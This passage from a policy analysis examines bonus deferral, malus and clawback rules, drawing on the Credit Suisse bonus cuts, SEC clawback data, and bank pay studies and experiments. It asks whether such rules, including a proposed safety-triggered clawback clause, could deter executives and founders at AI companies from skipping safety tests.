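Even malus can lead to a long legal fight, as it did at Credit Suisse. In May 2023, after the bank's state-backed rescue, the Swiss Federal Department of Finance ordered cuts to unpaid bonuses for just over 1,000 managers. The executive board lost all of them, the next level down lost half and the level below that lost a quarter. The department's *Federal Council measures concerning variable remuneration at Credit Suisse/UBS* (2024) puts the total at CHF 62 million.

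Twelve managers appealed and won in March 2025. The Swiss Federal Administrative Court's *No bonus reductions for former CS Managers* (2025) explains that the constitution protects contractual pay and that the banking law allowed only temporary limits while the state was supporting the bank. The court added that nobody had shown that any of the twelve had caused excessive risks.

The Federal Supreme Court reversed that decision on 15 October 2026. According to Blick's *Le TF confirme la suppression des bonus chez Credit Suisse* (2026), the court held that the law limited when the government could act, not how long the cuts could last. It found the cuts preventive rather than punitive, and proportionate because they rose with seniority. It also relied on warnings in the bank's pay plans that staff might lose their bonuses. Affected managers lost CHF 68,000 on average, compared with average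 cash pay of about CHF 1.4 million in their last year.

The case took more than three years, but the managers did not have the money during that time. Bluewin's *Federal Court halts bonus payments to former CS managers* reports that the Supreme Court had suspended the earlier ruling while it considered the appeal. If the state had been trying to recover bonuses already paid, the managers could have spent them during those years.

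The ministry never tried to order repayment, because the law gave it no power over pay that managers had already received. It told Credit Suisse to examine whether the bank could recover the money itself. According to Swissinfo's *Former Credit Suisse executives can keep bonuses*, the ministry had concluded by April 2024 that a clawback was unlikely to succeed. The government then proposed a law to make clawbacks possible, at least at banks whose failure would threaten the economy.

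UBS, which took over Credit Suisse, has had some success with a different group of payments. World Radio Switzerland reports that the bank is demanding more than CHF 650 million from former staff who received an "Upfront Cash Award" in Credit Suisse's last year. The first rulings favoured UBS, but most were not final. Clawback can therefore work on a large scale, but the bank has to pursue people through the courts, sometimes for CHF 100,000 or less.

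### Recoveries under the SEC rule

US companies must tick a box in their annual reports if they have corrected earlier accounts, and another if the correction made them check whether executives owed money. Ervine (2026), in *Clawbacks*, passes on counts by the analyst Olga Usvyatsky:

| First half of | Companies correcting accounts | Companies checking for excess pay | Companies reporting a clawback |
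|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 206 | 29 | 2 |
| 2025 | 169 | 70 | 6 |
| 2026 | 142 | 57 | 4 |

Only about 2 percent of the companies with corrections reported a clawback. A broader survey by Mark Borges of the pay consultancy Compensia, summarised in *Dodd-Frank Clawbacks* (Ervine, 2026), found 19 companies whose checks showed that executives owed money. These companies had recovered a total of $9.8 million by August 2026, with a median of $193,000. Wells Fargo's forfeitures after one scandal were almost 19 times that total.

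The count can be low even if companies follow the rule, because an accounting error leads to a clawback only if it raised the exact measure that determined someone's pay, as the insurance broker Marsh explains in *Perils broaden for executives as SEC finalizes clawback rules*. Macy's, for example, misclassified over $150 million in delivery expenses and recovered $600,000 in bonuses, according to the University of Colorado Boulder (2025). But a study described by Cooley PubCo (2024) found that companies treated fairly similar errors differently, and that many never checked whether a clawback was due.

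Borges found that some companies collected cash, while others cancelled earned bonuses or future share deliveries. Two waived repayment, one because it could not contact its former executives. These figures leave out recoveries under voluntary policies, which companies do not have to report in the same way. Intelligize's *Companies Going Above and Beyond Clawback Requirements* cites a survey in which about two-thirds of companies cover more executives than the SEC requires, and about two-thirds cover more kinds of pay.

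### Terms for new awards

An AI company could add the following recovery terms to the model clause on safety triggers:

> Each part of the Award remains subject to recovery for five years after it vests, or until the Panel decides any case then open, and the Executive does not finally earn it until then. After a finding, the Company must first cancel unvested awards and unexercised options, then take money held in escrow, then withhold other sums it owes the Executive where the law allows, and only then demand repayment. The Executive must return the shares or, if they have been sold, the proceeds, less any tax that cannot be reclaimed. The Executive must claim available tax relief and pay it to the Company. The Company may not insure, reimburse or otherwise compensate the Executive for the loss, including through new awards, and the Executive may not insure or hedge against it. Delaware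 law governs these terms, which the Executive's own lawyer has negotiated. The Company may sue within six years after the Panel's decision. In return for the Award, the Executive accepts the same terms for the earlier unvested awards listed in the schedule.

The order of recovery matters most, because the company then has to sue only for what it cannot cancel or withhold. Requiring the executive to return the shares or the sale proceeds matters because AI companies' share prices can change so much. Wells Fargo valued Stumpf's shares on the day he received them. Under that method, an executive whose shares were worth $5 million when they vested and $15 million when she sold them would keep the $10 million gain.

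These terms would not cover shares that a founder already owns. Under Delaware's corporate statute, a new restriction on selling shares does not bind existing shares unless their holder agrees to it or votes for it. A board that tried to confiscate a founder's shares would have an even weaker case.

Congress could pass a law that binds founders without their consent. A statute that confiscated their existing shares for past conduct would invite constitutional challenges, and a state law would also face the constitutional limit on states' power to impair contracts. A personal fine for future safety breaches would be simpler. Like the fine on Staley, it would be a debt the founder could pay from any asset, including shares that no award agreement covers.

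## Whether deferral and clawback change what executives do

An executive who cares only about money will compare the likely gain from haste with its likely cost. Forfeiture changes the decision only if:

> added chance of a lapse × chance that someone finds it in time × chance that the board acts × amount at risk > gain from haste

The first term includes only the extra risk from haste, because careful companies also have lapses. "In time" means before the deferral or clawback period ends.

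### The condition for a founder and a hired executive

Suppose a founder owns $21 billion of shares and has another $380 million in unvested RSUs and unexercised options, roughly Dario Amodei's position soon after Anthropic listed. Suppose also that releasing a model early adds a 1 percent chance that it causes serious harm, that there is a 50 percent chance someone traces the harm to the early release in time, and that the board then has a 50 percent chance of taking the full $380 million. The expected forfeiture is 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 × $380 million, or about $1 million. If the early release raises the share price by 1 percent, the founder gains $210 million. Offsetting that gain would require $84 billion in forfeitable pay, four times the value of the founder's shares.

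Much of the deterrent's weakness comes from the first term, which is 1 percent. If only actual harm triggers forfeiture, a hasty executive usually keeps the money because haste usually causes no harm. If skipping a safety test is itself a trigger, as in the model clause, the first term rises to 100 percent for anyone who skips one. The table adds a hired executive with $20 million in the company, half of it unvested.

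| Executive | Trigger | Amount at risk | Expected forfeiture | Gain from a 1% price rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | Serious harm | $380 million | $950,000 | $210 million |
| Founder | Skipped test | $380 million | $95 million | $210 million |
| Hired executive | Serious harm | $10 million | $25,000 | $200,000 |
| Hired executive | Skipped test | $10 million | $2.5 million | $200,000 |

The skipped-test trigger easily deters the hired executive, but the founder still comes out $115 million ahead.

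A 50% chance that the board acts is probably too high an estimate for senior executives. In the cases the PRA reviewed, UK banks that cut somebody's pay usually left senior managers' pay untouched. If the chance is only 20%, the hired executive's expected loss from skipping a test falls to $1 million, which is still five times the gain, and the founder's expected loss falls to $38 million.

### What the executive's own shares already do

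A lapse can also reduce the value of shares the executive already owns. If the founder's company lost 20 percent of its value when the harm became known, the founder would lose $4.2 billion. With an added 1 percent chance of harm and a 50 percent chance of discovery, the expected loss is $21 million. That is 22 times the expected forfeiture, and the loss would occur without a panel or contract. If haste instead added a 1 percent chance of an accident that destroyed the company, the expected loss would be $210 million, enough to cancel the gain.

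This only works for harms that investors expect to hurt the company through lost customers, damages or new restrictions. A near miss, or an injury to people who never sue, may not move the share price. Forfeiture is then the only financial penalty an executive faces, so it adds most where outsiders bear the harm. Tanaka and Thanassoulis (2017) make a similar distinction for banks. The case for compulsory clawback arises when shareholders' interests diverge from society's. If bankers were merely overpaid at their shareholders' expense, giving shareholders more say over pay would be enough.

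### Why longer deferral can backfire

Deferring bonuses may not make bankers more careful, though regulators tend to assume it will. A deferral rule does not change how much risk shareholders want, and Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2022) argue in *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* that shareholders design the contract and can change any part of it that the rule leaves alone.

In their model, a bank manager decides once how much care to take. Nobody else can see the decision, but more care makes the bank less likely to fail at any later date. The manager gets a bonus only if the bank survives until the payment date. The reward for extra care depends on two things:

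> incentive for care = value of the bonus to the manager × how much the bank's survival reveals about the manager's care

A later payment date increases the second term, because a careless bank is less likely to survive ten years than one. It reduces the first term, because the manager would rather have the money sooner.

In the paper's simplest case, a bank's chance of failing is the same every year. Suppose the manager discounts future pay by 20 percentage points a year more than shareholders do, and has no attractive offer elsewhere. The cheapest delay for shareholders is then five years. Getting the same care from the manager costs them 7 percent more if the law requires seven years, 36 percent more at ten years and five times as much at twenty. Shareholders respond to the higher cost by asking for less care, and with a long enough deferral the manager takes almost none.

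Moderate deferral works better when other employers are competing for the manager. The pay package then has to match their offers, and shareholders who want the manager to take more care pay later. Contracts that pay out early encourage less care, and a moderate minimum deferral period makes them more expensive. It does not affect contracts that already defer pay for longer, so shareholders shift towards those. Frontier developers compete fiercely for senior people, so this reasoning probably applies to their hired executives, and it supports deferring pay for four or five years rather than ten or more.

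A deferral period may reveal less about bad decisions at an AI company than at a bank. A bank that takes bad risks tends to fail eventually, while an AI company can skip safety tests for years and keep growing. Deferral at an AI company would therefore depend on audits and log reviews to find lapses.

Clawback that covers only bonuses adds nothing in this model. Shareholders who must defer a bonus until year four will already make it conditional on the bank surviving until then. They can also move some of the pay into salary. Extending clawback to salary stops them from avoiding it this way, but the extension helps only if the manager has good outside offers.

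Hoffmann and colleagues would rather make banks fund themselves with more of their shareholders' money, so that shareholders bear more of the losses and want the bank to take more care. The closest equivalent for AI companies is liability for harm to outsiders. Without liability, investors might ignore such a harm. If liability made the same harm cut the share price by 5 percent, the founder's expected loss would rise from zero to about $5 million, over five times the expected forfeiture. Pay rules would still be useful for near misses, where there is no damage to claim for.

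### How steep bonuses cancel a clawback

*Optimising pay regulations to correct for too-big-to-fail* (Thanassoulis and Tanaka, 2016) studies a bank whose lenders charge too little for risk because they expect the government to rescue it. Shareholders therefore profit from risky projects at taxpayers' expense.

Suppose such a bank would be worth $10 billion with a safe project and $11 billion with a risky one, even though the risky project has a 20 percent chance of failing. An executive who receives 0.1 percent of the bank's value gets $10 million for the safe project and $11 million for the risky one, and so chooses the risky one. If the bank has to claw back everything after a failure, the risky project pays the executive only $8.8 million on average, so the safe one becomes the better choice. The shareholders then add a bonus of 1 percent of any value above $10 billion. The risky project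 now pays $21 million, or $16.8 million on average after clawback, so the executive chooses it again.

Clawback therefore works fully in the model only if the regulator also limits how steeply pay rises with the bank's value. Stock options can make that rise steeper. The model also gives reason to doubt that debt-like pay discourages risk-taking. If lenders can see the bank's risk when the executive is paid, the price of the debt reflects that risk, and the executive loses nothing by choosing the risky project.

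Awards that depend on a market-value target, like those at Meta and SpaceX, make pay rise with company value about as steeply as any form of pay does. A board could add a safety clawback to ordinary RSUs and then offset its effect, perhaps unintentionally, by granting a large award for reaching such a target.

### Laboratory experiments

The Bank of England has run experiments on bonus caps and malus, though not on clawback. In *How do bonus structures affect risk and effort choices?*, Harris, Mercieca and colleagues (2019) first asked participants to invest an imaginary inheritance, to see how much risk they would take with their own money. They then randomly assigned participants to three kinds of bonus and asked them to invest for an imaginary bank. One group received a cash bonus proportional to any positive return. The second had the same bonus with a cap. The malus group lost the bonus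 if the investment failed in the following period.

People with the plain proportional bonus took more risk than they had with the inheritance. Those with a cap or malus were less likely to choose high-risk investments than the proportional group. But when the bonus also required a high return, all three groups took more risk, and the differences between them were no longer statistically significant.

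Malus had one advantage over the cap, which is that it does not limit the reward for effort. Participants could reveal more investments to choose from by doing tedious arithmetic. Nearly 20 percent of the capped group did not attempt a single sum, compared with 9 percent of the proportional group and 7 percent of the malus group.

In a later experiment with 253 participants, Harris, Tanaka and Soane found that people paid according to how well they did against their peers took more risk, and that malus and the cap restrained them much less. Participants took less risk when the bonus depended on their team avoiding a loss. The finding about peer-based pay is discouraging for AI, where companies race to release the best model and much of an executive's wealth depends on who wins.

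In a simulated market, making traders liable for their losses also seemed to reduce price bubbles more than capping their bonuses did (Baghestanian, Gortner and Massenot, 2015, *Compensation Schemes, Liquidity Provision, and Asset Prices*).

Random assignment makes these experiments good evidence that forfeiture can change choices. But the sums were small, and in the first experiment the malus group lost the bonus automatically when an investment failed, so nobody had to discover the failure or decide whether to act on it. That design set two of the four factors in the deterrence condition, the chance of discovery and the chance of enforcement, to 100 percent. Real companies find those two the hardest to achieve.

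### Studies of real pay rules

Evidence from real banks is harder to interpret, because regulators changed many other rules after the financial crisis. Kleymenova and Tuna (2021), in *Regulation of Compensation and Systemic Risk*, examined the UK's 2010 pay code, which required banks to defer part of bonuses. They found that UK companies' contribution to risk across the financial system, and their exposure to it, both rose after 2010, but rose less at banks than at other firms. The comparison is fragile, since according to De Angelis, Doshi and colleagues (2026), in *Deregulating Banker Pay*, the banks' reduced contribution to risk disappears when they are compared with EU or US banks.

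The EU's 2014 bonus cap produced no clear safety benefit. *Does the bonus cap work?* (Harris, Sakalauskaite and Tanaka, 2023) reviews a study by Colonnello and colleagues, who found that EU banks earned less for the risks they took after the cap took effect. Banks raised fixed pay enough to keep total pay unchanged for top executives whose bonuses had exceeded the cap.

De Angelis and colleagues studied the opposite change, the UK's removal of the bonus cap in 2023, using EU banks as a comparison. Total pay per top manager rose by about 19 percent relative to the EU banks, with variable pay up 32 percent and fixed pay down 15 percent. Bonuses rose relative to fixed pay nearly twice as much at banks that had relied heavily on bonuses in 2013, so almost a decade under the cap had not changed how those banks preferred to pay people.

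The study found little sign that extreme losses became more likely. But UK banks borrowed more, and their shares became 15 to 22 percent more sensitive to market movements. Tighter capital rules may have prevented a larger increase in risk, or the worst risks may take longer to appear. The study provides evidence about larger bonuses but little about forfeiture, because UK banks had to keep their deferral and clawback rules when the bonus cap ended.

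The closest study of deferral itself is *Measuring the effects of bank remuneration rules* (Sakalauskaite and Harris, 2022). In 2016 the UK lengthened the deferral period for some senior bankers from three years to five or seven and left it unchanged for others. The study followed 778 people at five large banks.

| Change from 2015 to 2016 | Longer deferral (298 people) | Same deferral (480 people) |
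|---|---|---|
| Total pay | Up 8.9% | Up 6.8% |
| Fixed pay | Up 10.9% | Up 8.9% |
| Bonus as a percentage of fixed pay | Down 5.3 points | Down 5.6 points |
| Part of bonus deferred beyond the legal minimum | From 4.7% to 2.2% | From 4.5% to 3.5% |

Banks seem to have compensated people for waiting longer, and to have cut back on deferral they had applied by choice. Promotions and a new accountability regime could explain part of the difference in pay, although the study found similar results for people the new regime did not cover. The table gives little support to the regulators' 2025 argument that long deferral pushes pay into salaries, since bonuses fell relative to fixed pay by about the same amount in both groups.

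The study measured pay, so it can't show whether anyone behaved more carefully. De Angelis and colleagues cite suggestive evidence on earlier bank pay from Kolasinski and Yang, who found that US financial institutions had more exposure to subprime mortgages, and a higher chance of financial distress, when their chief executives could cash out shares and options sooner. That fits the case for deferral, but institutions that were already reckless may have chosen to pay people sooner.

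Outside banking, Chan and colleagues studied US companies that adopted clawback policies voluntarily, before the SEC required them. Their 2012 paper found that restatements became less common after adoption. Their 2015 paper found that managers manipulated the accounts less but relied more on other ways of reaching profit targets, such as cutting research spending. A clawback that covers a few named safety tests could likewise lead executives to pass those tests and neglect other safety work. Companies that adopt clawback voluntarily may also be improving their controls, which would make the policy look more effective than it is.

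### Four side effects

Forfeiture rules might push up fixed pay, which they don't cover. The cap on bankers' bonuses did. Sakalauskaite and Harris found that when a banker's bonus came close to the limit of twice fixed pay, fixed pay grew about 5 percent more the following year than it did for similar colleagues. But only about 4 percent of bankers were that close, and a forfeiture rule sets no such limit. AI companies also have a reason to keep paying in shares, because replacing a $10 million RSU award with salary would cost them $10 million in cash. A board can also refuse to raise salaries to offset a forfeiture clause, or limit the increase.

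Concealment is more worrying because it weakens the rule and leaves the public exposed for longer. If a board raises the amount at risk by half, and executives respond by hiding problems so that the chance of discovery falls from one in two to one in three, the expected forfeiture does not change. The carpenters reported fewer injuries where they faced discipline, which suggests the danger is real. The model clause's discount for prompt disclosure partly addresses it, and boards should also spend money on detection before they increase the penalty.

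Clawback can also make executives too cautious. In the bank example with a 0.1 percent payment and full clawback, suppose the risky project was a sound investment that made the bank worth $12 billion without any prospect of a rescue. The executive would expect $9.6 million from it and would still choose the safe project. An overcautious AI executive might delay a model that fixes security flaws in the one it replaces. Tanaka and Thanassoulis, in *Fixing bankers' pay*, recommend penalising bad risk management instead of bad results. An executive who ran every required test and was unlucky should lose nothing. Some delay may be worthwhile when a mistake could hurt people outside the company, so a rule that slows releases slightly has not necessarily failed.

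Executives could also leave for companies without such rules. Kleymenova and Tuna found that, after the 2010 code, more chief executives left UK banks without being forced out than left other UK firms. However, a review by Harris and colleagues found that banks kept their best executives after the EU cap, and that chief executive turnover rose only at banks that were performing badly. Neither study shows what would happen at an AI company, where a rival can offer tens of millions of dollars to a single person. Someone who leaves would normally give up unvested RSUs anyway, so a malus clause on the same shares is a fairly small extra reason to go. A rival could still replace the forfeited pay, which only an industry-wide rule can prevent.

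### From bankers to founders

These results apply best to hired executives. In the 2016 deferral study, the average affected banker earned £943,000 a year, and bonuses were about as large as fixed pay, so losing a year's bonus would cost such a banker about half that year's income. But the founder in the first example would lose less than 2 percent of their holdings.

The theory also assumes that a board acting for shareholders sets the manager's pay. At Meta and SpaceX, the founder can replace the directors who set it. Making shareholders bear more losses might still influence founders, because they are the largest shareholders, but evidence from banks gives reason for doubt. Fahlenbrach and Stulz, cited by De Angelis and colleagues, found no evidence that banks did better in the financial crisis when their chief executives' incentives were better aligned with those of shareholders.

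Founders may also care more about beating a rival, or about what they think AI will do for the world, than about another billion dollars. Experiments with small cash bonuses can't show how such a person responds to losing money. If money does matter to them, the amount at risk has to grow with their holding. If the trigger is a skipped test, with even odds of discovery and even odds of action after that, the founder in the first example would need just over $840 million at risk, or 4 percent of the holding, to offset a 1 percent rise in the share price. A 40 percent escrow on an Anthropic co-founder's next permitted share sale could hold about $2.3 billion, which would be enough to offset a 1 percent gain, but a 5 percent gain would require $4.2 billion.
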